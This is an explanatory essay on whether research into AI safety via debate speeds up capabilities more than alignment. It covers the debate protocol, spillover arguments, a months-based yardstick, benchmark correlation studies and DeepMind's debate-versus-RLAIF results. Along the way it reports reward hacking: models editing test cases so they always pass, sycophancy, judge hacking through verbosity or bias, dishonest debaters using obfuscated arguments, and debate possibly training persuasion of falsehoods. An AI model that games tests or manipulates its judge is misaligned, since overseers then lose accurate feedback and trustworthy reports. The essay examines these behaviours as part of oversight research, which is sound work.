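# Does research on AI debate advance capabilities more than alignment?

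## What is AI debate, and why might research on it raise capabilities?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them wins. In training, the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They intended it as a contribution to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

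Research on debate may also make AI systems more capable, because a system that learns to argue well may get better at its tasks and at persuading people. Capability gains that result from safety research are called capability spillover. If the spillover from debate were large and the safety benefit small, work on debate would advance AI capabilities more than alignment.

### The supervision problem

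Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce outputs that earn more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then have people compare its answers and fit a separate reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to score well with the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey with the same title, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

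Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it could become a dominant way of training on tasks without known answers, because a general-purpose judge means developers don't have to design a reward for each task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), instead bases the reward on a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs the code against tests. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count verifiable rewards among the core drivers of recent progress in AI. But RLVR only works on tasks that a program can check, which excludes tasks like judging whether a research plan is wise.

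All of these rewards are proxies for what the developers want, and under enough training pressure a model tends to find where the two differ. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting these differences instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues write that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. With a human or AI judge, the exploits are subtler, and Kenton and colleagues mention sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution in RLHF, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty slows the model's movement but doesn't correct the errors in the reward.

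RLHF can teach a model to do things its trainers cannot, as long as they can recognise success. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could steer the robot through it, but any spectator can rate the result. The assumption fails when work is too long or too subtle to assess. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the debate paper, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

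Scalable oversight is the collective name for methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define the problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its alignment team announced in an accompanying forum post of the same title that it aims to scale up debate research dramatically, so any side effects would come from a growing research programme.

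### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither debater benefits from covering up for the other. Both can be copies of a single model, which then improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. After training, the model can answer without a debate, although it could also simulate one to strengthen its answer.

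Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person asking where to go on holiday. The first debater, Alice, says Alaska, but the person can't tell whether there is a better destination. The second debater, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening before Bob's last reply might have chosen wrongly. The debate continues until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

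The debaters never mention most of what they could say about the holiday, such as the quality of Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows one branch of it. If both debaters are strong, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

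Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hope that training by self-play would get close to that equilibrium and produce agents about as strong as those trained without safety measures.

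Part of the hope for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only problems in the class P. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. Each further round of reply adds another level of difficulty, because Alice now wins only if she has an opening statement that survives every reply Bob could make. In symbols, the answer is yes when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play optimally, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

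For example, a weak judge can settle a debate about how many primes there are up to some enormous number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it in the same way, Bob points again, and they continue until they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

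Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the only remaining limits could be the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them, rather than supervision. This raises a worry about capabilities, because removing a limit on supervision also removes a limit on what developers can train a model to do.

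Later theorists have found the analogy too generous. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 protocol assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters face the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in any feasible amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a solution for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole, and Li and colleagues improve on it. In their example, Alice needs a majority of the published papers on a topic to support her, and she claims that two thirds do. If the majority is against her, Bob has a one in four chance of exposing a false claim by checking one of the papers she counts on her side. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, he would have to check all fifty. Their protocol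 instead lets him win by showing that a small error would overturn her case.

The judge's workload need not be the obstacle. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places in the transcript that a judge needs to inspect to settle such problems grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise the more basic objection that a winning strategy for the honest side may exist without training ever finding it. They also doubt that an AI's advantage over people will come from solving worst-case problems of this difficulty, and think it is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not. They also show that on some problems the best learner makes d mistakes when the judge never errs, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on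 the order of d times k mistakes.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper also reports an experiment with machines as debaters and judge, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small image classifier, to guess a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. The judge saw only the six pixels that the players then took turns revealing, and the player whose digit it scored higher won. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the test images. With four pixels instead of six, accuracy rose from 48.2 per cent with random pixels to 85.2 per cent with debate.

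The liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. When the liar could win with any wrong guess by the judge, and so adapt the lie during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. However, the main result is stricter than it looks, because Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for every image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

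OpenAI's explanation is that a picture probably contains more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that do the same for a lie. That may be true of pixels, which the players could not falsify, but a debater who uses words can make things up. The players also differed from the judge in what they could see. This stands in for the case people care about, where they would differ in how well they can think. Nobody trained the players, and they chose each move with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations. So the experiment gives some evidence that honesty has an advantage in a game like this, but no evidence on whether playing it makes a model more capable.

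Another difficulty is the baseline. Random pixels are a poor source of information, so some of the improvement might have come from letting a player who had seen the picture choose the pixels, with or without an opponent. Experiments with language models therefore usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In both, the judge hears from an AI that knows more, so the difference between them comes closer to measuring what the opponent adds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes that comparison. It also separates debate before a judge from multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and take a majority vote. Multi-agent debate is a technique for getting better answers and has no weaker judge to assist, so an improvement it brings is not automatically an effect of safety research.

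### Where the capability gains might come from

Researchers suspect debate of raising two things, performance at tasks and persuasiveness. Irving and colleagues discussed both in 2018.

*AI safety via debate* openly aimed for strong agents, because a safe method that produces weak models will lose out to unsafe ones, and it expressed the hope that debate would not make agents weaker. OpenAI's post went further and described training AI systems for "far more cognitively advanced tasks than humans are capable of", in line with human preferences. Writing about reward modelling in the same year, Leike and colleagues wanted aligned training to have no drawbacks in cost or performance, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned agents. A contributor to *The "AI Debate" Debate*, an online forum discussion, thought a scheme like debate was unlikely even to be safe unless it was approximately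 competitive, because its honest answers have to hold up against a potentially malicious agent. These writers treat capability as part of the case for safety, so by their standards a finding that debate-trained models are strong would be a partial success.

Irving and colleagues considered that debate might make models weaker, because playing the game could take up capacity that a model might otherwise use for knowing the answer. They replied in part that "adversarial reflection is a good way to think", meaning that building a case for a position and then attacking it improves the result. They added that strong models might learn to argue against themselves without being trained to. That possibility weakens their first point as an argument that debate research raises capabilities, because debate training adds little to a model that would have acquired the habit anyway. Agents trained to debate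 also use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, and OpenAI acknowledges in its post that debate could lose to less safe methods that need less computation.

Merely matching an unrestricted system would not speed up capabilities, though. The stronger argument that debate research would do so concerns tasks that are hard to check, where RLVR cannot provide a reward and RLHF or RLAIF soon becomes prone to reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values. They also observe that a hacked reward both teaches bad behaviour and fails to teach the intended skill. In the coding example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one debater writes a change to a program and the other reviews it for flaws. If the reviewer helps the judge to reward sound code, the same training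 run makes the model both more honest and better at programming. Kenton and colleagues' debate training slightly raised a model's peak accuracy in mathematics. Li and colleagues note that developers have already used a debate-like scheme in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

The 2018 paper has a section on persuasiveness headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" A debater is rewarded for winning the verdict, so anything that sways the judge helps it, whether or not it has to do with the truth. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* warns that training could favour persuasive outputs over accurate ones. Reward hacking aimed at the judge is called judge hacking, a term *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models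 Do Not* (2026) uses for AI systems learning to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. Kenton and colleagues have already run into this problem, and had to limit the length of the critic's statements to stop it from winning nearly every exchange through verbosity.

Irving and colleagues replied that the rules don't force either debater to lie, since both may defend the same answer. If one tries to manipulate the judge, the other can win by pointing this out. They thought the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, would make the problem worse, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the two could agree on lies that sound consistent. They also noted that the danger isn't unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to exploit their reward functions.

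That last point is correct, and RLHF is open to the same charge. But this shows only that debate is no different in kind. Debate may still train persuasion more strongly, because the model faces an opponent who improves along with it, and the skill may carry over to conversations where no opponent is present to object. The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, doesn't settle this either. Its truth determines whether training mostly rewards persuading people of the truth or rewards convincing lies, but the model gets practice at convincing people in both cases. Even in the outcome that Irving and colleagues hoped for, both debaters tell the truth "in the most convincing manner possible".

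## What would have to be measured to say which effect is larger?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a capability. If alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, it overlaps with capability, because developers generally intend their systems to be good at things. The question that opens the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* illustrates this with chess. Programmers want a chess system to win, so winning more often makes it both more capable and closer to their intentions. The questioner then cites debate as an example, because it made image classification more accurate in the digit experiment.

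The digit experiment is a poor example of spillover. Debate helped a judge that saw only a few pixels, but an ordinary classifier that sees the whole digit does better, so the experiment didn't improve digit recognition. The questioner's other example, RLHF, is stronger. It began as an alignment technique, and it made GPT-4 both more responsive to its users' intentions and more useful.

The questioner posted the same question on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, where a respondent partly agreed. The respondent argued that if "capability" means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, alignment research is by definition a subset of capabilities research, but a very small one. The respondent gave faster chips, software libraries such as PyTorch, and the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) as examples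 of capability progress that isn't alignment progress. The questioner doubted even the example of chips, because GPT-4 gives users what they want more often than GPT-3 did, mainly thanks to more computing power. The respondent's own definition of alignment avoids this objection because it concerns what the AI is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds.

Even if alignment and capabilities research overlap only a little, debate could fall within the overlap and speed up AI a good deal. The broad definition of capability decides the question before anything is measured, because any oversight method that made a model more useful would count as capabilities research, however much it improved safety. A respondent in *Alignment and capabilities* reserves "alignment" for methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people and their institutions. By that standard, debate research has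 advanced alignment only if debate still works at that point, which nobody can observe yet. Asking what debate training changes in a model is more informative than deciding which label fits.

### New ability, elicitation and persuasiveness

Debate training gives a model new ability if the model can afterwards solve problems that it couldn't solve before, no matter how people prompted it or how often it tried. It elicits ability if the model could already solve the problems but usually didn't. A rough test is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If at least one of a hundred attempts is correct, and the trained model is correct on its first, the training has mostly elicited existing ability. This test only works for problems with long answers, because on a four-option question any model will hit the right option by chance within a few guesses.

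Eliciting an ability that a model already has is as useful and as dangerous as adding a new one, for whoever holds the model. But elicitation probably has a smaller counterfactual effect, because another developer could elicit the same ability with a different prompt or training method. Safety researchers also use elicitation when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that performs below its full ability will seem safer than it is.

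Persuasiveness can increase without any gain in accuracy. An increase in persuasiveness, unlike one in mathematical skill, may be harmful in itself. It can also reduce the benefit for alignment through judge hacking.

### A yardstick in months

Some capability gains are more worrying than others, and the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than their total. Nick Bostrom calls this idea differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues write that it is usually used to argue for speeding up technology that reduces risk and slowing down technology that increases it. *Differential intellectual progress* applies the idea to AI, where it means that work on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AI arrives before any other kind.

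*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* turns this into a rule for judging research. It argues that most alignment techniques for present-day systems bring powerful AI somewhat closer and also make a good outcome somewhat more likely, so they should be judged by the ratio of the two effects rather than with a yes or no. It objects that RLHF's ratio of acceleration to alignment is too high, because RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment that commercial products need and not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

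A simple yardstick puts both effects in the same unit. Suppose that a project brings a working oversight method forward by *a* months, and that it brings forward by *c* months the dangerous capability that the method is meant to control. Both figures are counterfactual, so they exclude whatever would have happened without the project. If the method would otherwise have arrived L months before the capability, it now arrives L + a − c months before it. The project has gained a − c months. (L is negative when the method comes too late.)

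Here is an example with invented numbers. Without the project, the dangerous capability arrives in month 48 and the oversight method in month 60, so the method is twelve months late. The project brings the method forward eight months, to month 52, but also brings the capability forward three months, to month 45. The method is now seven months late, a gain of five months.

If debate works on today's models but fails on superhuman ones, the project does not bring a working method any closer, so *a* is zero. Another method still arrives in month 60, and the capability still arrives in month 45. The project therefore lengthens the time the world has the capability without a working method from twelve months to fifteen.

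Nobody knows in advance which of these cases is real. If p is the probability that debate works on superhuman systems, the expected gain is 8p − 3 months, which is zero when p is 37.5 per cent. Someone who puts p at 50 per cent expects to gain one month, while someone who puts it at 25 per cent expects to lose one. They could agree about the result of every experiment so far and still disagree about whether the research should continue.

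The calculation uses the same *c* in both cases, but the values may differ. If judges in a debate often reach the wrong verdict, developers won't get much more capable models out of it. For the project to do real damage, debate has to stay accurate long enough to help build very capable systems and then stop working. This is plausible. A respondent in *Alignment and capabilities* recalls hearing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, say that all the techniques he knows of for aligning an AI with its users' intentions, including RLHF, stop working once the AI becomes capable enough.

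This measure leaves out several things, the most important of which is probably the rest of safety research. The project brings one method forward by *a* months, but all other safety work loses *c* months. If another line of safety work needs 50 months (again with invented numbers), it would have been two months late without the project and will be five months late with it. Some alignment researchers add that employing more people can't speed up the hardest work, because each step depends on concepts that come out of the previous one. If they are right, a project can have an *a* well above its *c* and still be a bad trade.

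The two quantities also affect each other. According to *AI safety tax dynamics*, the amount of effective safety work will depend on both how much people invest in it and how well they can automate it. A capability that arrives early might therefore bring safety work forward too, if it automates safety research sooner than capabilities research. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to a technology tree in a game, where each technology unlocks others. Whether a piece of research is good or bad on balance depends on what it makes possible next. A result on debate could matter little to developers while most of their training tasks have automatic checks, and a great deal once they run out of such tasks.

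Finally, some harms don't depend on which arrives first. A model that is unusually good at convincing people of falsehoods can do damage on the day of its release, even if oversight is well ahead of schedule, and so can an obedient model controlled by malicious people. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues that malicious actors can easily use current alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. So a positive a − c would show that debate research improves the timing of oversight, but these harms could still outweigh that gain.

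### Measuring capabilities externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a quantity that researchers could measure for a single method. They call it a capabilities externality, meaning the general capability a method adds while improving a safety metric. They compare two hypothetical models that both score better on such a metric, one of which also becomes more generally capable. They argue that greater capability can help or harm safety, so the overall effect of the more capable model is less clear.

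In Hendrycks and Mazeika's procedure, researchers measure how much a method improves performance on its safety goal, and then how much it raises scores that correlate with general capability, such as rewards in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those in a model's training data. Ordinary image classifiers tend to get better at it as they become more accurate. But some methods improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy, and these shift the balance towards safety.

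They also give examples of safety goals with predictable externalities. One is learning what users prefer, since users prefer smarter models. Another is truthfulness, which they say can consist of accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and honesty. Raising accuracy is capabilities research, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. This distinction is hard to apply to debate, because a debater might win more often by knowing more or by being more honest.

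Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply stronger models. Some debate research can follow this advice, because testing whether a judge benefits from hearing two existing models argue doesn't make either model more capable. Training experiments are harder to separate from capabilities work, because they study how training changes the debaters.

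The procedure would be easy to apply to debate, but it can't be used to tell which effect is larger, because the two scores have no common unit. If debate raised a judge's accuracy by five points and the debaters' mathematics score by two, that would not mean the safety effect was larger than the capability effect. The second step also covers only the model that the researchers trained, while much of the worry about spillover is about other developers who read the results and use them.

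### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) made a larger attempt in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety advances. They asked which safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, make this possible because scores rise whenever models become more capable.

They first collected models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The main analysis used 26 chat models. They put the scores in a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat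 models.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores, which depends only on how the models rank on each. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They repeated the calculation using the computation used to train each model in place of its capability score, where they could find or estimate it.

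For comparison, they give a correlation of 81.5 per cent between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts (scalable oversight) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
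| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions (scalable oversight) | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% | −22.5% |
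| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that two benchmarks used for scalable oversight, GPQA and QuALITY, are simply capability benchmarks. They add that many methods developed with such datasets tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability, and that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on mathematics performance.

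The figures support the conclusion about the datasets but not the one about the methods. GPQA and QuALITY are collections of questions, and better models answer more of them correctly. A typical debate experiment uses such questions to measure how much more often a judge is right after hearing debaters argue, and the debaters may read a passage that the judge can't see. The experiment compares two procedures with the same models, and the correlations don't measure that difference. Ren and colleagues make this distinction for the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probability estimates are. Across models it correlates with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, but they accept that it may isolate calibration well when researchers use it to compare techniques on one model.

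One objection is that holding the model constant is only a norm, and such norms have been weak in the past. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to distrust a developer who advertises a higher GPQA score as progress in oversight, but it isn't evidence that experiments which do hold the model constant measure capability.

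Ren and colleagues also list verbal arguments for and against scalable oversight, under the heading "dubious". The argument for it is that supervising superintelligent AI is impossible without it. The argument against it is that it is late-stage capabilities work, because developers will eventually need better feedback than crowd workers can give. The study was meant to replace arguments like these with measurement. But both could be true, and a correlation between GPQA scores and general capability isn't evidence for or against either.

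### Why correlations across models don't settle it

Critics of the study made a more general point in the replies to its forum summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The commenter shash42 suggested that more capable models may score better on safety because they came out later, when developers had more safety research to draw on. Anyone could also change a correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk, a co-author posting under that username, agreed that the correlations aren't evidence of an intrinsic or causal connection, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

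Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation of rankings doesn't show how far apart the scores are. If the best model beats the worst by only one point on a safety benchmark, nobody can advertise capability gains as a safety breakthrough, even if the rankings match perfectly. adamk largely accepted this too.

adamk also wrote that safety researchers should try to entangle more safety properties with capability, so that models become safer as they improve. Debate is meant to do exactly that. *The Sweet Lesson* gives it as an example of a safety method that should get better with more computation, since a longer and deeper debate is supposed to give more confidence in the outcome. If debate succeeded, judges would become more accurate as debaters became more capable, and the correlation between oversight and capability would be high. A benchmark that merely measured capability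 would give the same result.

Later work shows that such correlations can depend heavily on which models are tested and which metric is used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on up to 22 models. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the eighteen at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. On one benchmark, the correlation with a general knowledge test was +0.71 when they counted correct decisions about both safe and unsafe behaviour, but +0.16 when they counted only the safe cases. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better than seven but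 still a small sample.

It is also unclear whether safety is a single property that can be correlated with others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Rankings on one widely reported bias test were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Anyone claiming that debate improved "safety" by some amount would therefore need to name the test used.

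Better benchmarks and more models would not be enough to isolate the effect of debate research. The models in these studies differ in size, training data, developer and release date, and the data don't include whether a particular research project took place. If every developer adopted an idea from debate research in the same year, all later models might improve, and researchers could not identify the cause by comparing them. To measure the effect of debate itself, researchers have to start from the same model and change only whether it goes through debate, and to measure the effect of the research, they also have to trace who used it.

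### Tests that would bear on debate

No experiment will produce *a* or *c* in months, but experiments can measure things that both depend on, the most direct of which is performance. One experiment would train one copy of a model by debate, another by RLAIF with the same judge and, where a program can check the answers, a third by RLVR. Every run would get the same amount of computation, counting the opponent's statements and the judge's reading as well as the debater's own output. Each model would then answer new questions alone. If the debate-trained model is more accurate, particularly on kinds of task it never trained on, developers who care only about performance have a reason to adopt debate. If it only matches RLAIF, and does worse than RLVR wherever RLVR applies, the case for a large *c* is much weaker.

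The result can depend on when the runs are compared, because reward hacking can make an RLAIF run get worse after a peak. Comparing the runs at their peaks shows whether debate leads to greater skill, and comparing them at the end shows whether it resists hacking. But developers can stop at the peak only if they have a reliable way to detect it. They usually don't on hard-to-check tasks, so the comparison at the end is closer to what they would experience there.

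Measuring persuasiveness requires people who played no part in the training. Researchers would ask them how likely a claim is to be true, let them talk to either the debate-trained model or a copy trained in another way, and ask again. Half of the claims would be true and half false, and no opponent would take part. If debate training makes the model more convincing about false claims as well as true ones, it has taught persuasion in general, which counts against the research even if it also improves oversight. If the model becomes more convincing only when it is right, or no more convincing at all, there is less reason to worry about persuasion. Researchers would have to record refusals separately, because a model that declines to argue for a false claim may still be able to argue for it well.

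The size of *a* depends on whether debate keeps helping as the debaters pull further ahead of the judge. A suitable test keeps the judge fixed, brings in stronger and stronger debaters, and calculates the performance gap recovered:

(judge's accuracy with debate − judge's accuracy alone) ÷ (debaters' accuracy − judge's accuracy alone)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge alone is right 60 per cent of the time, the debaters 90 per cent, and the judge with debate 75 per cent. Debate has then closed half the gap between the judge and the debaters. If stronger debaters are right 98 per cent of the time and the judge with debate reaches 79 per cent, debate still closes half the gap, as its supporters would hope. If the judge reaches only 70 per cent, debate closes about a quarter of the gap. It still helps, but the trend suggests that it may not help with superhuman systems. The debaters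 should have trained to win debates before this judge, since otherwise they may not have found its weaknesses. Nobody has an answer key for questions beyond all human experts, so applying the results to those questions will always be an extrapolation.

Historical research would have to establish whether developers have adopted methods from debate research. The evidence would be developers' technical reports on how they trained their models, citations, shared code and dates. If teams use the methods to improve performance while nobody uses debate to supervise anything, that would favour the view that the research mostly advances capabilities. Use of debate in oversight, with no trace of it in ordinary training, would favour the opposite view. Similar methods don't prove influence, because a developer may have had the idea independently, and citations to multi-agent debate don't count as adoption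 of the safety research. Developers also keep many of their methods secret, so a lack of traces is weak evidence.

Hard-to-check tasks are the most important to test and the most difficult. Researchers could train models on work such as research plans, then have experts grade the results with plenty of time and without knowing which model produced which plan. They could also use tasks that a program can check, but withhold the check until training ends. If debate did no better than RLAIF, it would have failed to produce either of its supposed effects. If it did better, both sides could cite the result as support, because better feedback on such tasks helps with both oversight and capability.

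It would then matter which tasks the models had improved at. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues for improving models' conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, where nobody has access to the right answer. The hope is that this helps safety research more than it helps capabilities research. A study of debate could test the same hope by comparing how much debate-trained models improve at finding flaws in safety arguments with how much they improve at designing more powerful AI systems. A larger improvement at finding flaws would support the case for debate research, and the opposite result would support its critics.

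## What does training by debate do to a model?

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest thing to a three-way test of RLAIF, debate and RLVR, training copies of one language model on the same kind of mathematics problems. Debate made the model slightly more accurate than RLAIF did, but less accurate than RLVR did. The researchers consider it more important that the model went much longer without fooling the judge under debate.

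### The accuracy results

The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The judge solved 66.7 per cent of the test problems on its own. The model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker system supervised a stronger one.

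In the RLAIF runs, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate runs, the model played two roles. The generator wrote a solution, the critic argued that it was wrong, and the judge voted eight times after reading both. For example, if six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Both rewards changed the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Only the RLVR run used an answer key for training. In the other runs, the researchers used the key only to measure the results.

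| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as a performance gap recovered of 45 per cent. RLAIF is the baseline here and RLVR is the best case, so the calculation is:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

On a thousand new problems, a model trained by debate would answer about 21 more correctly than one trained by RLAIF, and a model trained with an answer key would answer about 26 more correctly than the debate-trained model.

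The 45 per cent figure is quite uncertain. If the intervals are roughly symmetric, the gain from debate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.5 points, or 15 to 75 per cent of the gap, even if the gap is exactly 4.67 points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but they concede that this is overconfident, because their method treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. They ran RLAIF three times, debate four times and RLVR once.

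RLAIF alone raised the model's accuracy by about six points and the critic added two, so most of the improvement didn't come from debate. Kenton and colleagues describe the model as having more latent ability than the judge from the start, and the quick early rise in its accuracy looks more like elicitation than new ability. But average accuracy can't distinguish elicitation from new ability, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the same problems in a hundred attempts before this training.

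### Why steady judging matters more than the peak

In the RLAIF runs, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. In the debate runs, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This difference matters most on hard-to-check tasks, where developers can't tell when to stop training and the rising reward suggests it is going well.

To track the hacking, Kenton and colleagues treated the judge as a test that sorts solutions into right and wrong, and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the answer key:

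MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

In an example with invented numbers, the generator gets 70 of 100 solutions right both before and after it learns to fool the judge.

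| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
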